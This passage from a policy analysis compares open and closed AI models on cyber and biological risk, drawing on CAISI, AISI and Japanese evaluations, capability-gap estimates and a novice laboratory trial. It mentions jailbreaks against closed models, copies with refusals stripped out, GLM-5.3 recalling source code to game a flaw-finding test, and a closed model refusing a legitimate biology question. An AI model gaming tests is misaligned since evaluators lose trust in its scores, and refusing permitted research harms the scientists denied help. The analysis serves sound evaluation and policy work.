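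Part of the gap between open and closed models in these tests comes from safeguards outside the model. CAISI tested the closed American models in their public form, including any filters that their developers run alongside them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with only the refusals that Z.ai had trained in. Results from Z.ai's own service could have been different. The comparison fairly reflects the options of someone choosing a model to misuse, but it doesn't show that Z.ai is worse than its rivals at training a model to refuse.

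Filters do not always make closed models safe. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Weak safeguards also do not show that anyone has used a model to cause serious harm. In October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the more than a month since its weights were released. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays this as an argument against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is useful evidence against the idea that release would immediately lead to disaster. But a month is short, victims often don't know which tools an attacker used, and Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

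### CAISI's results as a lower bound

CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound, meaning that the potential for misuse is at least as great as the tests indicate and may be much greater. It tried to get harmful help from the model only by writing prompts. It did not test any copy whose refusals someone had removed, although it notes that people can make such copies, so a misuser has more options than CAISI tested.

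Suppose Heron Code, the invented model from earlier sections, refuses 27 of 30 malicious requests. A tester can say that at least 10% of such requests get through. If the model is closed, that figure might be roughly right for ordinary users, because the provider can keep the refusals in place and ban people who keep trying. If it is open, the figure applies only to people who don't modify the model. People who do modify it are limited by what Heron Code is able to do, which the refusal test doesn't measure.

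This is a reason to classify open models by their capability, but capability scores can also be too low. A model that refuses a task scores nothing for it, as gpt-oss did on the Gryphon test. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place for its capability tests, although it switched off the filters around the closed models. This probably made little difference to the cyber scores, since GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI checked for refusals on ExploitBench tasks. But the same procedure could underestimate a dangerous open model that refuses more often.

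### Tests that would settle the question

The evidence so far consists of one developer's study of its own model, one large improvement by another developer, and several tests of refusals. None of this evidence measures how much hazardous skill different kinds of outsiders could add to a given open model. An independent laboratory could find out by running worst-case tests at several budgets.

Suppose Heron solves 40 of the 100 cyberattack tasks when its developer releases it, and experts regard solving 60 as dangerous. The table gives two invented sets of results.

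| Spent on further training | Tasks solved if skill is expensive to add | Tasks solved if skill is cheap to add |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| $10,000 | 41 | 52 |
| $1 million | 45 | 63 |
| $50 million | 65 | 66 |

A test of Heron as released would give the same score in both cases. If skill is expensive, a regulator could rely on that score with a margin of about five points, unless it was worried about governments and large companies. If skill is cheap, a group with $1 million could make Heron dangerous, so the regulator would have to classify Heron by its worst-case score. The gpt-oss study resembles the middle column, at least for cybersecurity in 2025. The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 fits either column because it shows only what a developer could do with a large budget.

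The laboratory would also need to give other open models the same treatment, which Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do. Otherwise it could not separate the danger of a new release from that of models already in circulation. It would need to repeat the tests after release, perhaps every six months. Methods improve and the same budget buys more computing power each year, so a model could move from the middle column to the last one even if its weights stayed the same.

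Government institutes already do part of this. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, and published one of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. To make these worst-case tests, CAISI would have to modify the models first and keep the modified copies and methods secure. It could publish only the scores, much as OpenAI did. Testing the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face this way would cost too much, but only a few base models are near the frontier at any time.

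Tests after release come too late to keep a dangerous model off the internet, but they can show how much first-release scores tend to understate what a model can do once modified. Regulators could use that evidence to choose a margin. The tests can also warn defenders when an older model has become more dangerous than its rating. GLM-5.2 would be a good first subject. Z.ai has shown that its base model can support a score of 54.4%, and an independent laboratory could test how much of that increase others could achieve.

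## How far open models trail closed ones in cyber capability

GLM-5.3 did much better than GLM-5.2 in cyber tests, but closed models were improving too. The capability gap is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open model matching it. Most estimates for cybersecurity in 2026 fall between four and seven months. The gap determines how long defenders have to prepare. It also affects marginal risk, because a release that almost matches the best closed models can give attackers more new help than one that is far behind. Differences among open models affect whether one rule can suit them all.

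### The British study of July 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, and the most capable models in its tests have always been closed. Its first public study of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two open models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. For each, AISI found a closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

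The evaluation started with 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight require an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

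GLM-5.2 kept pace at all four levels of difficulty, though eight expert tasks are too few to say much about the top level. The length of the attempts does not seem to explain the result, because each open model still matched the same closed ones when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed longer attempts.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. An attacker who already has access to the network must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and had not been among the best closed models in cybersecurity.

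AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because a step was too hard or because the model could not keep a long plan going. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that reaches step 11 there might not get nearly as far in a well-defended company.

The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could run V4 Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only if each has some chance of success, and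 on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

The study probably underestimates the open models' skills slightly, because AISI made no special effort to draw them out. AISI also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump of April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains it had seen.

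### CAISI's scale

CAISI combines the results of several tests into one cyber score for each model. It uses item response theory, a method from school exams that estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. CAISI gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. In the points on its charts, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400)).

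The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then 10^((θ − δ)/400). When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the other's odds of success.

Multiplying the odds of success by ten usually multiplies the success rate by less than ten. If the weaker model solves a task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. A model 400 points ahead has ten times those odds, 10 to 9, so it succeeds in 10 of every 19 attempts (53%). The table gives the success rates for other leads.

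| Weaker model's success rate | 100 points ahead | 200 points ahead | 400 points ahead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 16% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

How much a given lead matters therefore depends on the task. If the weaker model solves a task 10% of the time, a model with a 400-point lead solves it frequently, but the same lead makes little difference on a task that both models solve easily.

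### CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber skill as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result for narrow tasks. CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind closed models in cybersecurity and six months behind overall.

CAISI's results include two current cyber tests. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult problems in the style of hacking competitions, and ExploitBench, described in the previous section, tests whether a model can build attacks on browser software. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive problems. V4 Pro solved about 32%, which CAISI estimated from part of the test. The table compares three closed models with GLM-5.2, with each lead converted to points using the odds on that test alone.

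| Closed model | CTF-Archive | Lead over GLM-5.2 (39.3%) | ExploitBench | Lead over GLM-5.2 (21.4%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 64 points | 38.1% | 142 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 227 points | 40.7% | 161 points |
| Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 188 points | 57.2% | 276 points |

On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 0.705/0.295, or 2.39, and GLM-5.2's are 0.393/0.607, or 0.65. The ratio between them is about 3.7, which gives GPT-5.5 a lead of 400 × log₁₀(3.7), or 227 points. These conversions are rough because each test mixes easy and hard tasks, which makes the leads look smaller than they are, and because ExploitBench gives partial credit.

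The leads still show what a combined score leaves out. CAISI's method assumes that a model has one level of cyber skill across all kinds of task. But Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 was more than twice as large on ExploitBench as on CTF-Archive. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about level on CTF-Archive, given the margin of error, but Mythos Preview was well ahead at building attacks. A regulator worried about working attacks would learn more from ExploitBench alone than from the combined score.

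### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint test results on 23 July in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

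Kimi K3 came closer to those models on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, and the two most reliable had done so in six and seven runs out of ten.

With one success in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, someone who can make 20 separate attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access and told it to, which they could not have learned from an average of 17 steps out of 32.

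The assessment of Kimi K3 was less thorough than CAISI's work on GLM-5.2. The model's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so its place on CAISI's scale was based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes therefore gave its score a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

### Tests of GLM-5.3 in the autumn

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, Fasano and colleagues report. GLM-5.3 averaged about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, on ExploitBench, according to 日本時事新聞. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, which raises scores relative to a single attempt.

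Japan's AI Safety Institute repeated the test with one attempt per task, but its first run was misleading. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16, below the 2.80 that GLM-5.2 had scored earlier. The testers checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. They corrected the settings of the software that connects the model to the test, then tested both models again.

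| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest level | Tasks at one of the top three levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

On seven of its eight best tasks, GLM-5.3 could run code of its own choosing. All 41 tasks cost about $679 and took 74 hours. Four weeks before publishing these results, the institute had reported that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open models only to a limited extent. That was fair for GLM-5.2 but not for GLM-5.3, which was already available.

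The Japanese institute warns against reading too much into these scores, because it tested one part of the browser by itself, without the protections that surround it in normal use. The flaws were also already public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen fixes or even finished attacks during training. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) partly address the first concern in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. They found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

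There is better evidence for the second concern. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs the testers examined, the model had recalled the original code from memory, which made the planted flaws easier to spot. Closed models do this too, so it may not distort the comparison between open and closed models much. But scores on familiar software can exaggerate how well any model would do on software it has never seen.

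GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, which are harder to solve from memory because they require a series of dependent steps across a network. The model had to choose a route, recover from failed attempts and coordinate several machines. Irregular had seen closed models progress in the same way, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3 arrived. That gap does not mean GLM-5.3 was only as good as GPT-5.2, but AsiaOne reports that it still trailed the leading models.

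### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the gap between open and closed models using an index that combines many tests. In October 2025 it put the average gap in general capability at three months. In May 2026 it estimated a gap of four months for the period since January, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a separate index for cybersecurity, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model in October.

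| Tester | Open model | Skill | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AISI | V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, early 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber score | 6–7 |

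CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about whether open models trail closed ones by more in cybersecurity or in general. They used different tests and different open models, so they could both be right about what they measured. For the same reason, a four-month gap in one source and a seven-month gap in another are not evidence that open models are falling further behind.

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from the mix of tasks tested. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a result that implies a gap of only about four months in building attacks, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The Japanese score of 52% supports this, because it is close to the 57% CAISI recorded for Mythos Preview. A combined index that also covers other skills could still put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind.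 Even GLM-5.2 looked stronger on some tasks. In June, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it about level with American models at detecting flaws and at investigation, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Long attacks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose one model succeeds at each of 32 steps 98% of the time and another 95% of the time. They would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first would complete the whole attack in 52% of runs and the second in only 19%. This may be one reason AISI found a longer gap on the network than on narrow tasks.

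Testers' setup mistakes also make open models look weaker than they are and the gap look longer. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without them. In the Japanese test, correcting the settings raised GLM-5.3's score from 4% to 52%. Providers of closed models have usually solved such problems before a tester connects to their service, but a tester who runs an open model has to find them alone.

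To guard against this, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. It used a compressed version of the model, which seems to be the one Z.ai runs for customers. Even careful testers get slightly different results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, 24% in the joint assessment later that month, and 21% in the Japanese institute's tests after its corrections. A difference of two or three points between models tested by different institutes therefore means very little.

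The measured gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind Opus 4.6, but it could not measure the gap to Mythos Preview in months because no open model had matched that model yet. Since a gap in months can be measured only after an open model catches up, it may be a poor guide to how soon open models will match the newest closed ones. GLM-5.3's exploit scores are the first good evidence that an open model has nearly repeated the April jump, at least for one kind of task.

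The starting date also matters for defenders. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Those organisations had about four months with such a model before GLM-5.3 appeared. A hospital outside the programme had no such tool in April, so it could make less use of those months.

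### Whether openness, compute or general ability predicts cyber skill

A category rule needs a feature that is easier to check than cyber skill and correlates with it. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking alongside several other models, and the results can be used to test three candidate features. The table combines CAISI's scores with Epoch AI's general index and estimates of training compute, measured in operations. Cybench contains problems from hacking competitions, and CVE-Bench known flaws in web software.

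| Model | Weights | Training compute | General index | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 66 × 10²⁴ | 150.0 | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| Opus 4 | Closed | No estimate | 143.4 | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| gpt-oss | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 | 49.5% | 42.2% |

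Whether a model is open only loosely predicts its cyber skill. The closed models did better overall, but gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on Cybench. By the autumn of 2026 the overlap was larger, and GLM-5.3 clearly beat the closed Opus 4.8 in the Japanese test. The open models also differed so widely from one another that openness alone gave little idea of how dangerous each one was. DeepSeek's original R1, which is not in the table, scored 16.7% on Cybench, a third of gpt-oss's score. In 2026, even GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, were far apart on ExploitBench.

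Compute is no better a guide to capability. Epoch AI's estimates for eight open models from May 2025 to January 2026 all lie between 4.0 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so a compute limit would barely have distinguished them. A limit of 10²⁵ would have exempted all eight but covered GPT-4 from 2023, which used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ and scores far lower on the general index than any of them. One of the eight, Kimi K2.5, scored slightly higher on the index than xAI's Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much compute, although Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative. A very large difference in compute may still be informative among models released at about the same time. GPT-5 used more than ten times as much as the open models in the table and scored highest on Cybench by a wide margin.

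A general index comes closest to being useful, but it can be badly wrong about an individual model. It correctly puts GPT-5 first but puts gpt-oss last of the five, although gpt-oss came second on Cybench. The index scores have wide margins of error, so their exact order means little. The problem is clearer with individual tests. The original R1 and gpt-oss scored 72.6% and 71.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, yet gpt-oss scored three times as high on Cybench.

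The same thing happened with newer models. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were within about two points of each other on the tests of software engineering, science and mathematics, but GLM-5.2 did better on CTF-Archive and got much further in AISI's network. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.8 on GPQA while scoring little more than half as much on ExploitBench. A regulator could use a general index as a quick first screen, if the threshold is low enough to catch a model like gpt-oss, but the index would be a poor basis for the final classification.

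### Small steps and sudden jumps in 2025 and 2026

The open models released in summer 2026 did not improve in small steps. The objection that many small increases can add up to a large one assumes that open models do. In the table, the scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from the joint assessment, and the score for GLM-5.3 comes from the Japanese test.

| Open model | Announced | ExploitBench | Rise over the previous best | Tasks where it could run any code |
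|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 24% | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 32% | 8 points | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 52% | 20 points | 7 |

The best open score more than doubled in two months, and most of the gain came from a single release. A rule that let each new model score up to ten points higher than the last would have allowed Kimi K3 and stopped GLM-5.3, while a rule that compared each model with the best closed one would have allowed all three models.

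Scores also rose in jumps with earlier releases. On Cybench, the best open score in CAISI's comparison went from 16.7% with R1 to 35.5% with R1-0528 and 49.5% with gpt-oss, all within about seven months of 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, didn't raise that score, but it raised the best open score on CVE-Bench by 8 points. A limit on the increase from each release could have caught the large jumps, so this record supports judging marginal risk more strongly than the invented examples of steady drift do. The objection remains, because a developer could still split a large jump into smaller releases.

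The table also shows why the size of a step can mislead. Kimi K3's 8 points included no full attacks, while GLM-5.3's 20 points included seven, the first by any open model on this test. A regulator who tracked only the percentage would have seen that the second step was two and a half times as large as the first, but would have missed that it included the first full attacks.

To apply any rule about marginal risk, a regulator also needs a test result before the weights are public. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would hold the weights back for two weeks, according to Axios. CAISI's assessment appeared almost three weeks after those two weeks ended, and the corrected Japanese scores did not appear until 30 October. During the two weeks, a regulator would have had to obtain early access to the model or rely on Z.ai's own scores, which turned out to be close to the Japanese ones.

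### A common test for open and closed models

One laboratory could resolve much of the disagreement about the gap by testing GLM-5.3 and a series of closed models, from GPT-5.2 onwards, on the same tasks and with equal effort. The tasks would have to include at least one network with active defenders and use problems that were unpublished when the models finished training, so that no model could have memorized the answers. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on networks as well as on single attacks, the gap would be about four months for the skills that matter most. If it matched only the closed models of early 2026 on networks, its skill at building attacks would be an exception, and defenders would have more time to prepare for complete operations.

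More runs would also make the estimates more precise. If a model completes a network in 10 of 100 runs, its true rate probably lies between 5% and 18%, a much narrower range than Kimi K3's. At the prices AISI quotes, 100 full-length runs would cost about $4,600 with GLM-5.2 and $8,500 with Opus 4.6, which a government institute can easily afford.

To find out whether a category rule could work, the laboratory could try to predict the cyber scores of 20 or 30 open and closed models from their openness, training compute and general ability. The largest error matters most. If every prediction were within 50 points of the actual score on CAISI's scale, a regulator could rely on the predictions for most models and test only those near the threshold. If some were 200 points too low, a model predicted to solve a task 10% of the time could actually solve it 26% of the time, and the regulator would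 have to test every model that might be dangerous.

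## Whether biological risk fits the same classes

Most of the evidence on further training and the capability gap comes from cybersecurity, where testers can let a model attack an isolated network and see whether it gets in. Biology has no test this direct, because nobody would let a novice try to make a dangerous virus to find out how much a model helps. Testers use harmless substitutes and infer the danger from them. Biology also has a second kind of model, trained on genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text, which rules written for chatbots may not cover.

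### Language models and biological models

A general language model such as Kimi K3 can advise a person by explaining a method, finding relevant papers or suggesting why an experiment failed, so the main worry is that people with little training will be able to do things that used to take an expert. A biological model works directly on biological data, for example by predicting how a protein folds, and using it well usually takes training in both biology and computing. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some of these models could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. That worry is mainly about people who are already skilled.

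Biological models can also be small. Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes from many forms of life, comes in a version with 7 billion parameters, compared with 501 billion for Beam, the open language model described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Executive Order 14110 set a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters, so the smaller Evo 2 would have fallen below it regardless of its capabilities.

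Training compute may not work any better. GovAI notes that policymakers chose compute limits for chatbots because they thought compute strongly predicted what a chatbot could do, and that nobody knows how far this holds for biological models. The 2023 order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. That would catch more of them, but it still relies on the assumption that more hazardous models take more compute to train.

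Refusals are even less useful because many biological models take in data and return data, with no conversation in which to decline. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, says that existing safety rules fit these models badly because the rules focus on refusals and content filters. Language models used for biological work can refuse, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a test in which a model's refusals were a poor guide to how hazardous its protein designs were.

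The two kinds of model are also starting to work together. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), AI agents can already choose and operate some biological tools, which reduces the expertise a user needs. An agent may also be able to rebuild a tool that the developer has withheld. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of the closed model without biological safeguards recreated published biological AI tools from their scientific papers, reaching 78% to 107% of the published performance.

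A language model and a biological tool could therefore each pass a test alone and still be hazardous together. The Forum recommends testing them in combination, but ten language models and 57 tools would make 570 pairs. A laboratory could reduce the work by testing only the strongest language models with the tools that cause the most concern.

### Virology scores of open language models

Reflection AI tested the virology knowledge of Beam and three other open models: DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6. All four scored above human experts, and their scores were close together. A regulator who set a capability threshold at expert level would therefore classify all four as hazardous, but one who looked only at marginal risk would probably allow Beam's release, because people could already download models with similar virology knowledge.

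Cyber tests have separated the leading open models much better than biological tests have. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, so a threshold between their scores would have made a practical difference. To rank open models by biological danger, a regulator would need harder tests or tests of something other than knowledge.

SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, with its outside filters off. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for experts. SecureBio excluded refused questions, so the score measures knowledge rather than willingness to answer. The model scored about three points higher than its predecessor on this test but lower on two other biology tests. Reflection AI may have set up its tests differently, so comparing the two reports does not establish how many months open models are behind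 closed ones in biology. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss, an open model, had already come close to the closed model o3 a year earlier.

All these scores may be somewhat too high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a model can look more capable than it is when the test questions resemble its training data.

SecureBio also has a test that classifies requests instead of models. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the test's 542 prompts fall into three tiers:

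- the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks models should not help with
- risky topics that should be open to verified researchers
- ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about

The provider of a closed model could apply all three tiers by checking who its customers are, but the developer of an open model can't check who uses it and so has to train it to help either everyone or nobody with the middle tier.

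Strict refusals also hinder research. In a small comparison, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how a molecular biologist asked several models a legitimate question about a diagnostic technique. The closed model Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Kimi K3 and V4 Pro answered, and the biologist graded both at 85% at their highest settings, compared with 75% for the closed Opus 5. One question and one grader cannot establish which model is best, but the refusal is a realistic example of why a biologist might want an open model.

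### A laboratory trial with novices

A model's high score in virology would matter less if people could not turn its advice into laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of whether they can. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five harmless tasks that stand in for skills a misuser would need. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

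The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no protocols and no help from staff. The researchers registered the design in advance, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

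The main result was the share of people who completed a core sequence of three tasks. The table compares it with what people had expected.

| Share completing the core sequence | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Prediction by specialists and expert forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

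Only four people with models and five without completed the sequence, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far worse than expected, and the forecasters wrongly predicted that models would more than double the success rate.

The models may still have helped. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made a person 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so this estimate implies a rate of about 9% with models, and plausibly anywhere from 5% to 15%.

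So few people completed the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completion, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

The participants had access to Claude Opus 4, the model Anthropic had warned might significantly help people with a basic technical background to make weapons. Most of them were science or engineering students, so they were fairly similar to the people Anthropic described. The trial is therefore modest evidence that Opus 4 did not give such people significant help, and that Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 extra deaths a year applies to stronger models. The participants could also use o3, so adding an open model as strong as gpt-oss would probably not have changed the result much.

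A real attempt at misuse would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. It would be harder because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a whole project. But a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with experience and get better at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved considerably since the summer of 2025.

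The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop leading models, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum's members might welcome a finding that models help little, but the trial was registered in advance and assessed blind, so their interest is unlikely to have affected the outcome.

### Inferring danger from test scores

Language models helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of biology problems, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did even better, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could.

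Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. A novice can copy a correct answer from a model, but still has to learn how to handle equipment and recognise when an experiment is going wrong. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Hong and colleagues add that novices often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Models frequently gave wrong advice on one technical task, and participants with access to them were no more likely to choose the right materials than those without.

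For this reason, a high test score probably overstates how much a model helps beginners. The score may be a better guide to how much the model helps a trained biologist, who can ask precise questions and notice mistakes. A regulator that bases a threshold on test scores therefore needs to specify whose abilities it is worried about. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns people with basic technical training, so tests written by and for experts are an indirect way to check whether a model meets it.

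Specialists interpret the evidence differently. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial casts some doubt on this for novices but provides little evidence about people with more skill. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a later RAND report, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", although capabilities were advancing very quickly. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, also stresses the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and real-world risk.

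Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release, so they cannot replace the tests. The practical work in Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, about as long as Z.ai needed to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, and they published the results six months later. Developers could run an occasional trial to find out which quick tests best predict laboratory success, and then rely on those.

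### The index of biological tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI-enabled biological tools in 2025. Zakaria explains that the researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They scored each of the 57 on how useful its capabilities would be for misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the two scores.

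| Class | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The counts for Red and Amber come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. More than 60% of the 13 Red tools were open source, which means at least eight.

The results support judging biological tools individually. A rule for the whole category would have restricted the 29 tools that needed no immediate action along with the 13 that did. The rule would probably be even less accurate across all 1,131 tools, because the researchers chose the 57 for their advanced capabilities.

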